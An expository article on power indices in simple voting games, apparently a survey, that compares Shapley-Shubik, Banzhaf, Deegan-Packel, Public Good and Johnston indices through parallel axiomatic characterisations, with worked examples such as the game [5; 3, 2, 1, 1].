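# Axiomatic characterisations of power indices that differ in one axiom

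## Voting games, power indices and axioms

A power index is a rule that assigns each member of a voting body a number representing that member's share of, or influence on, the body's decisions. The body may be a council of states, a shareholders' meeting, or a parliament in which disciplined parties vote as blocs. Researchers have computed power indices for the US Electoral College, the Council of the European Union, the UN Security Council and the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund. The theory belongs partly to the study of voting and partly to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can secure by acting together.

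These indices describe a voting rule. They are useful for comparing the roles that the rule gives to different members, or for finding out who gains and who loses when it changes. They are of little help in predicting the next vote because they leave out nearly everything except the rule, including the issue being decided, the members' friendships and their skill in debate.

Voting weight alone is not an adequate measure of power. *Voting Power* (Napel 2017) shows this with a council of three members who hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and pass proposals by simple majority. Any two members have a majority and no member has one alone, so the member with 15 per cent is exactly as powerful as the member with 48 per cent.

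Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the idea that voting power can be out of proportion to voting weight to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787. Martin feared that large states voting as blocs would dominate the House of Representatives by more than their numbers warranted. He was right that this can happen, but with the 13 state blocs of the time, each state's power would have been almost exactly proportional to its seats, by the measure now usual for such questions.

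### Simple games

Let $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ be the set of voters, and call any subset of $N$ a coalition. A simple game $v$ assigns each coalition $S$ the value 1 if its members can pass a proposal by themselves (a winning coalition) and 0 if they cannot (a losing coalition). The coalition of all voters must win, $v(N) = 1$; the empty coalition must lose, $v(\emptyset) = 0$; and adding members must never turn a winning coalition into a losing one, so $v(S) \le v(T)$ whenever $S \subseteq T$.

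This definition allows two coalitions with no member in common to both win. Some real rules allow this too. Napel mentions parliaments in which less than a majority can set up a commission of inquiry. *Mergeable weighted majority games and characterizations of some power indices* (Armijos-Toro, Alonso-Meijide and Mosquera, 2024) keeps such games in the class for generality.

A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that loses if any one member leaves. $M(v)$ is the set of minimal winning coalitions, and $M_i(v)$ is the set of those that contain voter $i$. Adding members never makes a winning coalition lose, so $M(v)$ determines the game, because a coalition wins exactly when it contains a minimal winning coalition. The simplest games have only one minimal winning coalition. In the unanimity game $u_S$, that coalition is $S$, so a coalition wins exactly when it contains every member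 of $S$.

In a weighted majority game $[q; w_1, \dots, w_n]$, each voter has a weight of zero or more, and a coalition wins when its members' weights sum to at least the quota $q$. A voting rule can be a weighted majority game even if it doesn't mention weights. For example, the UN Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen, with no veto from any of the five permanent members. Napel notes that, ignoring abstentions, the same coalitions win if each permanent member has weight 7, each of the other ten members has weight 1, and the quota is 39.

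Four voters are enough for the well-known power indices to differ. In the game [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], the quota is 5 and the minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. Voters 2, 3 and 4 have only 4 votes together, so nothing passes without voter 1. Kurz (2018), in *The Power of the Largest Player*, arrives at the same game from a community association whose four property owners hold 50, 26, 15 and 9 per cent and decide by a two-thirds majority. A simple game is defined by its winning coalitions, and both sets of weights produce the same ones.

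### Swings, null players and symmetric players

A swing for voter $i$ is a losing coalition that $i$ turns into a winning one by joining. Voter $i$ is a critical member of a winning coalition if the coalition loses when $i$ leaves. Each swing $S$ for $i$ corresponds to exactly one winning coalition in which $i$ is critical, $S \cup \{i\}$, so counting either gives the same total. The game [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] has five winning coalitions.

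| Winning coalition | Total weight | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 5 | 1, 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 6 | 1, 2 |
| {1, 2, 4} | 6 | 1, 2 |
| {1, 3, 4} | 5 | 1, 3, 4 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 7 | 1 |

Voter 1 is critical five times, voter 2 three times, and voters 3 and 4 once each. All five index values below follow from this table.

A null player is a voter who belongs to no minimal winning coalition. Some works, including *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (2026), define a null player as a voter who has no swing. The two definitions are equivalent. If $i$ belongs to a minimal winning coalition, the rest of that coalition is a swing for $i$. Conversely, if $S$ is a swing for $i$, then $S \cup \{i\}$ contains a minimal winning coalition. That coalition must include $i$, because otherwise it would be a subset of $S$ and $S$ would win.

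The game [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] has no null player, but [16; 9, 9, 7, 3, 1, 1] has three. The American lawyer John Banzhaf used these latter weights in 1965 for the county board of Nassau, New York. Any two of the three large voters reach the quota of 16, while one large voter with all three small ones reaches at most 14. The small voters can therefore never affect a result, although they hold 5 of the 30 votes.

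Two voters $i$ and $j$ are symmetric if, for every coalition $S$ that contains neither, $S \cup \{i\}$ wins exactly when $S \cup \{j\}$ wins. Voters 3 and 4 in the four-voter game are symmetric. Kurz's two smallest owners are also symmetric, although one holds 15 per cent and the other 9.

### Unions and intersections of games

Two simple games $v$ and $v'$ on the same voters can form new ones. In the union $v \vee v'$ a coalition wins if it wins in at least one of the two games; in the intersection $v \wedge v'$ it must win in both. The four-voter game is itself a union, since a coalition wins in it exactly when it contains {1, 2} or contains {1, 3, 4}:

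$$[5; 3, 2, 1, 1] = u_{\{1,2\}} \vee u_{\{1,3,4\}}.$$

A coalition wins in the intersection of those two unanimity games only if it contains both {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, and so every member of the committee. The intersection is therefore the unanimity game of the whole committee.

The union of two simple games is always a simple game, but the union of two weighted majority games need not be a weighted majority game. Armijos-Toro and colleagues give an example with five voters, and their argument works with four. Let a coalition win if it contains {1, 2} or {3, 4}. If this rule had weights $w_i$ and a quota $q$, then $w_1 + w_2 \ge q$ and $w_3 + w_4 \ge q$, so the four weights would sum to at least $2q$. But {1, 3} and {2, 4} both lose, so the same weights would sum to less than $2q$, which is a contradiction. An axiom about unions of games can therefore constrain power indices on the class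 of all simple games but be useless as it stands on the class of weighted majority games.

### Five power indices

A power index $f$ gives every game $v$ in some class a list of numbers $f_1(v), \dots, f_n(v)$, one for each voter. Of the many indices in the literature, Soh Voutsa (2020), in *Deegan-Packel & Johnston spatial power indices and characterizations*, names five as the best known: those of Shapley and Shubik, Banzhaf, Deegan and Packel, Holler and Packel, and Johnston. Felsenthal and Machover regard only the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf measures as important. They also distinguish between power as influence over whether proposals pass and power as the share a voter can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide, which helps to tell the five indices apart.

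The Shapley-Shubik index came out of work on dividing a prize. It applies to simple games the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953 for cooperative games in general. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, had the design of legislatures in mind, and warned that a voting system can conceal a bias that nobody intended. Imagine that the voters join a coalition one at a time, in random order, with all $n!$ orders equally likely. In each order exactly one voter turns the growing coalition from losing into winning, and this voter is pivotal. The index of voter $i$ is the proportion of orders in which $i$ is pivotal. Voter $i$ is pivotal right after the members of $S$ have joined exactly when $S$ is a swing for $i$. If $S$ has $s$ members, they can arrive in $s!$ orders and the voters after $i$ in $(n-s-1)!$ orders,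 which gives

$$SS_i(v) = \sum_{S \in \eta_i(v)} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!},$$

where $\eta_i(v)$ is the set of swings for $i$. With four voters a swing with one or two members has weight 1/12, and a swing with three members has weight 1/4. Voter 1 has the swings {2}, {2, 3}, {2, 4}, {3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, so the index is 4/12 + 1/4 = 7/12. Voter 2 has {1}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}, which makes 3/12 = 1/4. Voter 3 has only {1, 4} and voter 4 only {1, 3}, so each gets 1/12. A direct count confirms the last figure: voter 3 is pivotal in just two of the 24 orders, 1-4-3-2 and 4-1-3-2.

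Although a vote only divides the committee into yes and no, Napel argues that the order of the voters matters because support for a motion often builds up step by step, starting with the keenest members. The pivotal voter is then the least keen of those whose support the motion needs, and can extract concessions. Felsenthal and Machover insist, however, that it is a common mistake to think the index is justified only if some such account of bargaining holds.

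The Banzhaf index starts from influence. The British geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose published the idea in 1946, other researchers forgot it, and Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. It is the number of a voter's swings divided by the number of coalitions that the voter could join:

$$B_i(v) = \frac{|\eta_i(v)|}{2^{n-1}}.$$

The Banzhaf index is the probability that voter $i$'s vote settles the outcome if every other voter decides by tossing a fair coin. With four voters the denominator is 8, and the critical positions in the table give (5/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8). Penrose also saw that, under the same assumption, a voter's chance of success (being on the side that prevails) is one half plus half the Banzhaf index. For voter 1 this is 1/2 + 5/16 = 13/16. A direct count gives the same figure, because of the 16 ways the committee can split, voter 1 is on the yes side of all five that pass and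 on the no side of eight of the eleven that fail.

The four Banzhaf numbers sum to 5/4. Many users divide each number by this sum so that the total is 1, which gives (1/2, 3/10, 1/10, 1/10). Felsenthal and Machover traced this step to one of Banzhaf's followers but could not establish which one. Napel advises care with the normalised version, because its numbers can no longer be read as probabilities.

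Deegan and Packel (1978), in *A new index of power for simple n-person games*, returned to the division of a prize. Their index rests on three assumptions: only minimal winning coalitions form, each of them is equally likely, and the members of the coalition that forms share the prize equally. The expected share of voter $i$ is then

$$DP_i(v) = \frac{1}{|M(v)|} \sum_{S \in M_i(v)} \frac{1}{|S|}.$$

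In the four-voter game, the coalitions {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4} each form with probability 1/2. Voter 1 receives half the prize in the first and a third in the second, for an average of 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/3) = 5/12. Voter 2 gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and voters 3 and 4 get 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 each. An argument for considering only minimal coalitions, which goes back to the political scientist William Riker, is that the other members would throw out anyone they did not need rather than share the prize with a freeloader. Felsenthal and Machover find no argument "even remotely convincing" for the other two assumptions.

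Manfred Holler's Public Good index of 1982, also called the Holler-Packel index, keeps the minimal winning coalitions and drops the division of the prize. If what a coalition wins is a public good, such as a law that its members wanted, one member's enjoyment takes nothing from another's. Each member of a minimal winning coalition therefore scores a full point, whatever the coalition's size, and the index is the voter's share of all the points:

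$$PG_i(v) = \frac{|M_i(v)|}{\sum_{j \in N} |M_j(v)|}.$$

Voter 1 belongs to both minimal winning coalitions, and every other voter belongs to one. There are five memberships in total, so voter 1 has 2/5 and the others have 1/5 each.

Johnston's index has a more accidental history. In 1977 the geographer R. J. Johnston used the normalised Banzhaf index to study decision-making in the European Communities, and the critic Michael Laver objected that two parties who can each bring down a coalition ought to share the credit for it. Johnston met the objection halfway in 1978. He kept all the winning coalitions that have at least one critical member, but divided a single point per coalition equally among its critical members. Freixas and Pons (2019), in *A probabilistic unified approach for power indices in simple games*, write the result as an average. Let $Q(v)$ be the set of winning coalitions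 with at least one critical member, $Q_i(v)$ the set of those in which $i$ is critical, and $c(S)$ the number of critical members of $S$. Then

$$J_i(v) = \frac{1}{|Q(v)|} \sum_{S \in Q_i(v)} \frac{1}{c(S)}.$$

All five winning coalitions in the table have a critical member, so each voter's total is divided by five. Voter 1's total is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1 = 17/6, which gives 17/30. Voter 2's total is 3/2, which gives 3/10. Voters 3 and 4 each have a total of 1/3, which gives 1/15 each. Felsenthal and Machover object that the index adds an element of prize-sharing to a measure of influence, and so has no coherent justification.

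| Index | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/4 |
| Banzhaf, normalised | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Public Good | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Johnston | 17/30 | 3/10 | 1/15 | 1/15 | 1 |

Freixas and Pons show that four of these rows fit a single scheme, in which a coalition forms and its critical members split one unit equally. The four indices differ in which coalitions can form and how likely each one is. If all coalitions that can form are equally likely, the scheme gives Johnston's index when every winning coalition with a critical member can form, and the Deegan-Packel index when only minimal winning coalitions can. If a coalition's probability is instead proportional to its number of critical members, the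 wider set of coalitions gives the normalised Banzhaf index and the minimal ones give the Public Good index. In the four-voter game, the coalition {1, 3, 4} forms with probability 1/5 under Johnston's assumptions and 3/10 under those for the normalised Banzhaf index, because it has three of the ten critical positions in the table.

This comparison is tidy but limited. The Shapley-Shubik index is not among the six known indices that Freixas and Pons derive from their models, and most people have no firm view on whether a coalition with three critical members is more likely to form than one with two. Axioms offer another way to compare indices, using general conditions on how an index should behave.

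### Three shared axioms and parallel characterisations

In this literature, an axiom is a condition that a power index may or may not satisfy. Three axioms recur very often. Let $f$ be a power index on a class of simple games.

Efficiency fixes the total. The voters' numbers sum to 1 in every game $v$ of the class:

$$\sum_{i \in N} f_i(v) = 1.$$

The null player property gives nothing to voters who never matter:

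$$f_i(v) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } i \text{ is a null player in } v.$$

Symmetry gives interchangeable voters the same number:

$$f_i(v) = f_j(v) \quad \text{whenever } i \text{ and } j \text{ are symmetric in } v.$$

Napel uses anonymity, an axiom closely related to symmetry. It requires that when the voters swap names, their numbers are swapped in the same way. Anonymity implies symmetry because if $i$ and $j$ are interchangeable, swapping them leaves the game unchanged, so their numbers must be equal.

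Efficiency is a natural requirement if the numbers are shares of a prize. It is much less obvious if they measure influence, because the members of one committee may have more influence in total than the members of another. The Banzhaf index in its original form is not efficient, since its values in this game sum to 5/4. The indices in the other five rows of the table satisfy all three axioms in every simple game, so the axioms do not single out one index.

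A characterisation is a set of axioms that only one index satisfies on a stated class of games. Checking that the index satisfies the axioms is usually routine. Proving uniqueness is harder, because one must show that the axioms determine the number assigned to every voter in every game of the class. The class is part of the theorem, since a uniqueness proof that works on one class may fail on a smaller one. For example, an axiom about unions may relate games that the smaller class does not contain, and a proof that relies on those relations then fails.

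Characterisations of different indices are parallel when their axiom sets are the same except for one axiom, called the distinguishing axiom. Armijos-Toro and colleagues present three parallel characterisations on the class of all simple games, which share efficiency, the null player property and symmetry. Pradeep Dubey characterised the Shapley-Shubik index in 1975 by adding transfer, which relates the indices of two games to those of their union and intersection. Deegan and Packel characterised their own index in 1978, and Holler and Packel characterised the Public Good index in 1983. Both characterisations add a mergeability axiom, which makes the index of certain unions of games a weighted average of the indices of the games combined. The two mergeability axioms differ only in the weights.

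According to Armijos-Toro and colleagues, such parallels show what the indices have in common and where they differ, and help researchers select the index that suits a given problem. In the four-voter game, voter 1 holds 7/12 of the power by the Shapley-Shubik index, 5/12 by Deegan-Packel and 2/5 by the Public Good index. The rankings also differ, since the Public Good index puts voter 2 level with voters 3 and 4 while the other two place voter 2 above them. All three indices satisfy the same three axioms, so those axioms alone cannot explain these differences.

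## What the three shared axioms settle and what they leave open

Efficiency, the null player property and symmetry determine the index in some games simpler than [5; 3, 2, 1, 1]. The most important of these are the unanimity games, because every simple game is a union of them.

### Games with a single minimal winning coalition

Let $f$ be any power index that satisfies the three axioms, and let $S$ be any non-empty coalition. Then in the unanimity game $u_S$

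$$f_i(u_S) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{|S|} & \text{if } i \in S, \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } i \notin S. \end{cases}$$

The proof uses each axiom once.

1. The only minimal winning coalition is $S$, so a voter outside $S$ belongs to none and is a null player. The null player property gives this voter 0.
2. Take two members $i$ and $j$ of $S$, and any coalition $T$ that contains neither. The coalition $T \cup \{i\}$ lacks $j$ and $T \cup \{j\}$ lacks $i$, so both lose. Hence $i$ and $j$ are symmetric, and symmetry gives them the same number.
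3. By efficiency, all the numbers sum to 1. The voters outside $S$ contribute nothing to the sum and the $|S|$ members contribute equal amounts, so each member gets $1/|S|$.

Indices with very different formulas therefore agree here. For the Shapley-Shubik index, the pivotal voter is the last member of $S$ to arrive, and each member is equally likely to be last. For Johnston's index, the critical members of every winning coalition are exactly the members of $S$, so they share each coalition's point equally. The Banzhaf index in its original form is not efficient and can give a different answer. In the four-voter game $u_{\{1,3,4\}}$, each member of the coalition has two swings out of a possible eight, so gets 1/4 instead of 1/3.

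The same reasoning works whenever all the non-null voters are symmetric. In the council with 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes, each member must get 1/3. On the Nassau County board, each of the three large voters must get 1/3 and each of the three small ones 0. All indices that satisfy the three axioms therefore agree on these two bodies.

### Games in which the axioms leave a choice

In [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] no voter is a null player, and the only symmetric voters are 3 and 4. Write $a$ for voter 1's number, $b$ for voter 2's and $c$ for the number that voters 3 and 4 share. All that the three axioms require is

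$$a + b + 2c = 1.$$

Two of the three numbers remain free. The Shapley-Shubik, Deegan-Packel, Public Good, Johnston and normalised Banzhaf indices are five different solutions of this equation. Another solution is the rule that splits power equally among all voters who are not null players, which gives everyone 1/4 here.

The index that Dan Felsenthal proposed in 2016 gives yet another result, (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) explains the reasoning with the same game, except that voters 1 and 2 have swapped names. The voter who belongs to both minimal winning coalitions would not share the prize with two partners when one is enough, so only the smallest winning coalition, {1, 2}, forms and takes everything. Voters 3 and 4 get 0 although neither is a null player.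 The null player property permits this because it only requires that null players get 0.

More indices that satisfy all three axioms are easy to construct. *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees* (2014) notes that dividing a positive index by its total makes it efficient. Squaring each voter's number of swings and then dividing by the total of the squares gives (25/36, 1/4, 1/36, 1/36) in the four-voter game, and the index defined this way for every game satisfies the three axioms. So does any weighted average of two indices that satisfy them. Packel and Deegan (1978), in *An Axiomatized Family of Power Indices for Simple n-Person Games*, developed a family of indices by letting the probabilities of the minimal winning coalitions vary while their members still share equally. If {1, 2} forms with probability $p$ and {1, 3, 4} with probability $1-p$, voter 2 gets $p/2$ and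 voters 3 and 4 get $(1-p)/3$ each. Setting $p = 1/2$ gives the Deegan-Packel numbers, $p = 2/5$ the Public Good numbers and $p = 1$ Felsenthal's.

The axioms allow some absurd solutions. One is $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, which gives no power to the only voter whose support every proposal needs. Others include negative numbers.

Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and Fiestras-Janeiro, in *Power Indices and Minimal Winning Coalitions in Simple Games*, consider the Parliament of Andalusia after the March 2015 election, when five parties held 47, 33, 15, 9 and 5 of the 109 seats and a majority required 55. The smallest party is a null player and the middle three are symmetric despite their different sizes, so the three axioms fix every other party's value once the largest party's is known. The indices agree on three of the four axioms, but the largest party's value varies widely between them.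 It is 1/3 under the Public Good index, 3/8 under the Deegan-Packel index, 1/2 under both the Shapley-Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices, and 9/14 under the Johnston index.

The three axioms usually leave the index partly undetermined. They fix the whole index only when all the voters who are not null players are symmetric. If there are $s$ such voters, the voting rule must be "at least $k$ of these $s$ voters", for some $k$ from 1 to $s$. Counting these rules for every possible group of voters gives $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ games of this kind.

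| Voters | Simple games | Games in which the three axioms fix the index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 12 |
| 4 | 166 | 32 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 80 |

The three axioms are weak because each applies to one game at a time. An index could follow the Shapley-Shubik formula in one game and the Deegan-Packel formula in the next without violating any of them. It could even switch formulas when a null player joins the committee, although the minimal winning coalitions stay the same. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) needs a separate axiom to exclude this kind of switch in measures of concentration.

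Adding another plausible condition on single games doesn't necessarily narrow the choice to one measure. Herne and Nurmi (1993), in *The Distribution of A Priori Voting Power*, discuss a list of requirements that includes symmetry, zero for powerless voters, and local monotonicity, meaning that a voter with more votes never gets a smaller number than a voter with fewer. They find the list plausible, but singling out one measure takes "further technical requirements". In the three classic characterisations, the further requirement is an axiom that connects different games.

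### Every simple game is a union of unanimity games

To win in a simple game $v$, a coalition must contain some minimal winning coalition $S$, which is the same as winning in $u_S$. Every simple game is therefore the union of the unanimity games of its minimal winning coalitions:

$$v = \bigvee_{S \in M(v)} u_S.$$

The four-voter game has two such pieces. The Andalusian parliament has four, one for each way of forming a majority without a superfluous party.

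For any non-empty list of non-empty coalitions, none of which contains another, exactly one simple game has that list as its minimal winning coalitions. That game is the union of the coalitions' unanimity games. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues prove both facts for a wider class of games, in which a coalition's success may also depend on how the other voters group themselves.

By the lemma, any index that satisfies the three axioms gives (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) in $u_{\{1,2\}}$ and (1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3) in $u_{\{1,3,4\}}$. A fourth axiom can supply the missing rule for getting from these two lists of numbers to the index of the union.

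### The three classic sets

Two games are mergeable if no minimal winning coalition of one contains a minimal winning coalition of the other. All the minimal winning coalitions of both games therefore remain minimal in their union. The two mergeability axioms apply only to such pairs, while transfer applies to any two simple games.

| Characterisation | Shared axioms | Distinguishing axiom | Index of the union $v \vee v'$ | Resulting index |
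|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey 1975 | Efficiency, null player, symmetry | Transfer | $f(v) + f(v') - f(v \wedge v')$ | Shapley-Shubik |
| Deegan and Packel 1978 | Efficiency, null player, symmetry | DP-mergeability | Average of $f(v)$ and $f(v')$, weighted by the number of minimal winning coalitions | Deegan-Packel |
| Holler and Packel 1983 | Efficiency, null player, symmetry | PG-mergeability | Average of $f(v)$ and $f(v')$, weighted by the total membership of the minimal winning coalitions | Public Good |

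Shapley's 1953 axioms characterise his value for cooperative games in general, but Dubey's *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975) shows that they do not specify a unique value on simple games alone. Dubey restored uniqueness by replacing one of them with the transfer axiom, and the resulting value was again the Shapley value.

### The shared uniqueness proof

A single proof, by induction on the number $r$ of minimal winning coalitions, shows that for each of these sets of axioms, at most one index satisfies them all.

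If $r = 1$, the game is a unanimity game and the lemma gives the answer. Now let $v$ have the minimal winning coalitions $S_1, \dots, S_r$ with $r > 1$, and suppose that the axioms already determine $f$ in every game with fewer than $r$ of them. Split off the last coalition:

$$v = w \vee u_{S_r}, \qquad w = u_{S_1} \vee \dots \vee u_{S_{r-1}}.$$

The game $w$ has $r-1$ minimal winning coalitions and $u_{S_r}$ has one, so the axioms determine $f$ in both. The two games are mergeable because no minimal winning coalition of $v$ contains another. Either mergeability axiom then gives $f(v)$ as a weighted average of $f(w)$ and $f(u_{S_r})$, with weights that depend only on the minimal winning coalitions.

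With transfer there is one more term to check, since the axiom gives

$$f(v) = f(w) + f(u_{S_r}) - f(w \wedge u_{S_r}).$$

A coalition wins in the intersection exactly when it contains $S_r$ and at least one of $S_1, \dots, S_{r-1}$. Every minimal winning coalition of the intersection is therefore one of the sets $S_1 \cup S_r, \dots, S_{r-1} \cup S_r$, and there are at most $r-1$ of these. So the axioms also determine this term, and therefore $f(v)$.

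Alonso-Meijide and colleagues use this induction for both mergeability axioms and change only the weights in the last step. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* takes all the unanimity games together, adding and subtracting the indices of their intersections. *The Public Good index for games with several levels of approval* (2021) extends the method by adapting Holler and Packel's proof to games in which votes and outcomes can have more than two levels.

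The induction proves that at most one index satisfies each set of axioms. It doesn't prove that one exists, and a careless choice of fourth axiom can rule out every index. Suppose the fourth axiom required the index of the union of two mergeable games to be the plain average of their indices, and that any one of three voters could pass a proposal alone. The union of $u_{\{1\}}$ and $u_{\{2\}}$ would then have the index (1/2, 1/2, 0), and adding $u_{\{3\}}$ would give (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). But the three voters are symmetric, so each must get 1/3, and no index can satisfy all four axioms. A complete characterisation therefore also requires a check that the index in question satisfies every axiom, as the three indices in the table do.

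### Logical independence

Safokem (2023), in *On Axioms and Validity Domains in Game Theory*, requires the list of axioms in a characterisation to be minimal, so that none follows from the others (logical independence). A redundant axiom would make the comparison between parallel characterisations misleading. If symmetry followed from the other axioms in one set but not in another, both sets would list it, but it could be dropped from the first without changing which index the axioms characterise.

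The standard way to prove independence is to find, for each axiom, an index that fails it and satisfies all the others. For example, an index that satisfies the other three axioms but not efficiency shows that efficiency does not follow from them. The three classic sets require twelve counterexamples in total, though some indices are used more than once.

| Axiom that fails | With transfer | With DP-mergeability | With PG-mergeability |
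|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Half the Shapley-Shubik index | Twice the Deegan-Packel index | Twice the Public Good index |
| Null player property | $1/n$ for every voter | $1/n$ for every voter | $1/n$ for every voter |
| Symmetry | 1 for the pivotal voter in a fixed order | Each minimal winning coalition gives its whole share to its lowest-numbered member | The same, with coalitions weighted by size |
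| Distinguishing axiom | Deegan-Packel index | Shapley-Shubik index | Shapley-Shubik index |

Halving or doubling an index changes its total, but voters with equal values stay equal, zeros stay zero, and all three rules for unions are preserved. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* halves the Shapley-Shubik index for this purpose, and Armijos-Toro and colleagues double the indices they characterise. For transfer, the Banzhaf index in its original form is a less contrived example. It satisfies transfer, as *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) points out, along with the null player property and symmetry.

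Giving everyone $1/n$ gives null players a positive share, but it is efficient and symmetric. It also satisfies each rule for unions, because the shares are the same in every game. The examples that violate symmetry favour some voters because of their names. If the order is 1-2-3-4, voter 4 is pivotal in the unanimity game of the whole four-member committee and gets 1, although all four voters are interchangeable. Under the rules in the other two columns, voter 1 gets everything in $u_{\{1,2\}}$ and voter 2 gets nothing.

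The last row can be filled in without calculating with unions. The Deegan-Packel index satisfies the three shared axioms. If it also satisfied transfer, it would equal the Shapley-Shubik index by Dubey's theorem, but the two differ in [5; 3, 2, 1, 1]. The same argument works for the other two entries, so the parallel characterisations provide counterexamples for one another.

Independence means that one cannot drop an axiom entirely, but a weaker version of it may be enough. The uniqueness proof applies efficiency, the null player property and symmetry only to unanimity games, so it would still work if these three axioms held only for those games and the fourth axiom held for all games.

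Whether an axiom is redundant also depends on the class of games. A committee of two has only four possible rules: voter 1 decides, voter 2 decides, both must agree, or either can act alone. The three shared axioms determine the index for all four, as *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* notes for the Shapley-Shubik index. With two voters, the three classic indices therefore coincide, and the shared axioms imply transfer and both mergeability axioms.

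## The transfer axiom and the Shapley-Shubik index

Shapley's axioms of 1953 apply to all cooperative games, in which a coalition may be worth any amount instead of only 0 or 1. They include versions of the three shared axioms and one more, additivity. If $v + w$ is the game in which each coalition is worth the sum of its values in $v$ and $w$, additivity requires

$$f(v + w) = f(v) + f(w).$$

A player who takes part in two separate games should therefore expect from the pair the sum of what each is worth to them.

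Every power index on simple games satisfies additivity automatically, because the sum of two simple games is never a simple game. The whole committee has the value 1 in each game, so it has the value 2 in the sum. Averaging the two games doesn't help, because a coalition that wins in only one of them then gets the value 1/2. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (2019) gives this as the reason why simple games need a different axiom. The rest of Shapley's list consists of the three shared axioms, which the Deegan-Packel index also satisfies.

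Shapley and Shubik missed this problem in 1954, when they claimed that any scheme for assigning power in a committee must either give their index or lead to a contradiction. They cited Shapley's uniqueness proof as evidence. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the claim is false, because the proof covers the class of all cooperative games and does not carry over to simple games. Dubey's *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* gave the first correct characterisation in 1975.

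### From additivity to transfer

For any two numbers, $x + y = \max\{x, y\} + \min\{x, y\}$. A coalition's value in the union of two simple games is the larger of its two values, and its value in the intersection is the smaller. Hence

$$v + w = (v \vee w) + (v \wedge w).$$

The sum is not a simple game, but $v$, $w$, their union and their intersection all are. If $f$ is additive on all cooperative games, then

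$$f(v) + f(w) = f(v + w) = f(v \vee w) + f(v \wedge w).$$

Leaving out the middle term gives Dubey's axiom, later known as transfer:

$$f(v \vee w) + f(v \wedge w) = f(v) + f(w) \quad \text{for all simple games } v \text{ and } w.$$

Transfer is thus a consequence of additivity that involves only simple games. Since the Shapley value is additive, the derivation also proves that the Shapley-Shubik index satisfies transfer. *Alternative axiomatic characterizations of the Shapley and Banzhaf values* (1995) extends Dubey's result to all cooperative games and shows that an axiom weaker than additivity is enough to determine the Shapley value uniquely on that class.

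In the four-voter game [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], transfer gives

$$f(v) = f(u_{\{1,2\}}) + f(u_{\{1,3,4\}}) - f(u_{\{1,2,3,4\}}).$$

The three shared axioms determine every term on the right.

| Game | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_{\{1,2\}}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| plus $u_{\{1,3,4\}}$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| minus $u_{\{1,2,3,4\}}$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| equals [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

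These numbers match those found earlier by counting orders, although this calculation uses no orders of voters. The whole committee wins in both unanimity games, so their sum gives it the value 2. Subtracting $u_{\{1,2,3,4\}}$ corrects this double count and brings the value back to 1.

For a game with minimal winning coalitions $S_1, \dots, S_r$, applying transfer to one coalition after another produces an inclusion-exclusion formula:

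$$f(v) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq I \subseteq \{1, \dots, r\}} (-1)^{|I|+1} f(u_{S_I}), \qquad S_I = \bigcup_{k \in I} S_k.$$

The unanimity games of single coalitions have a plus sign, those of unions of two coalitions have a minus sign, those of unions of three have a plus sign, and so on. The formula follows from the transfer axiom alone. If the three shared axioms also hold, voter $i$ gets $\pm 1/|S_I|$ from every union $S_I$ that contains $i$.

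Suppose, for instance, that a coalition of four voters wins if it contains {1, 2}, {2, 3} or {3, 4}. The formula has seven terms. The whole committee appears twice, once as the union of {1, 2} and {3, 4} and once as the union of all three coalitions. These two terms have opposite signs and cancel, which leaves

$$f(v) = f(u_{\{1,2\}}) + f(u_{\{2,3\}}) + f(u_{\{3,4\}}) - f(u_{\{1,2,3\}}) - f(u_{\{2,3,4\}}).$$

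Voters 1 and 4 get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each, and voters 2 and 3 get 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 each.

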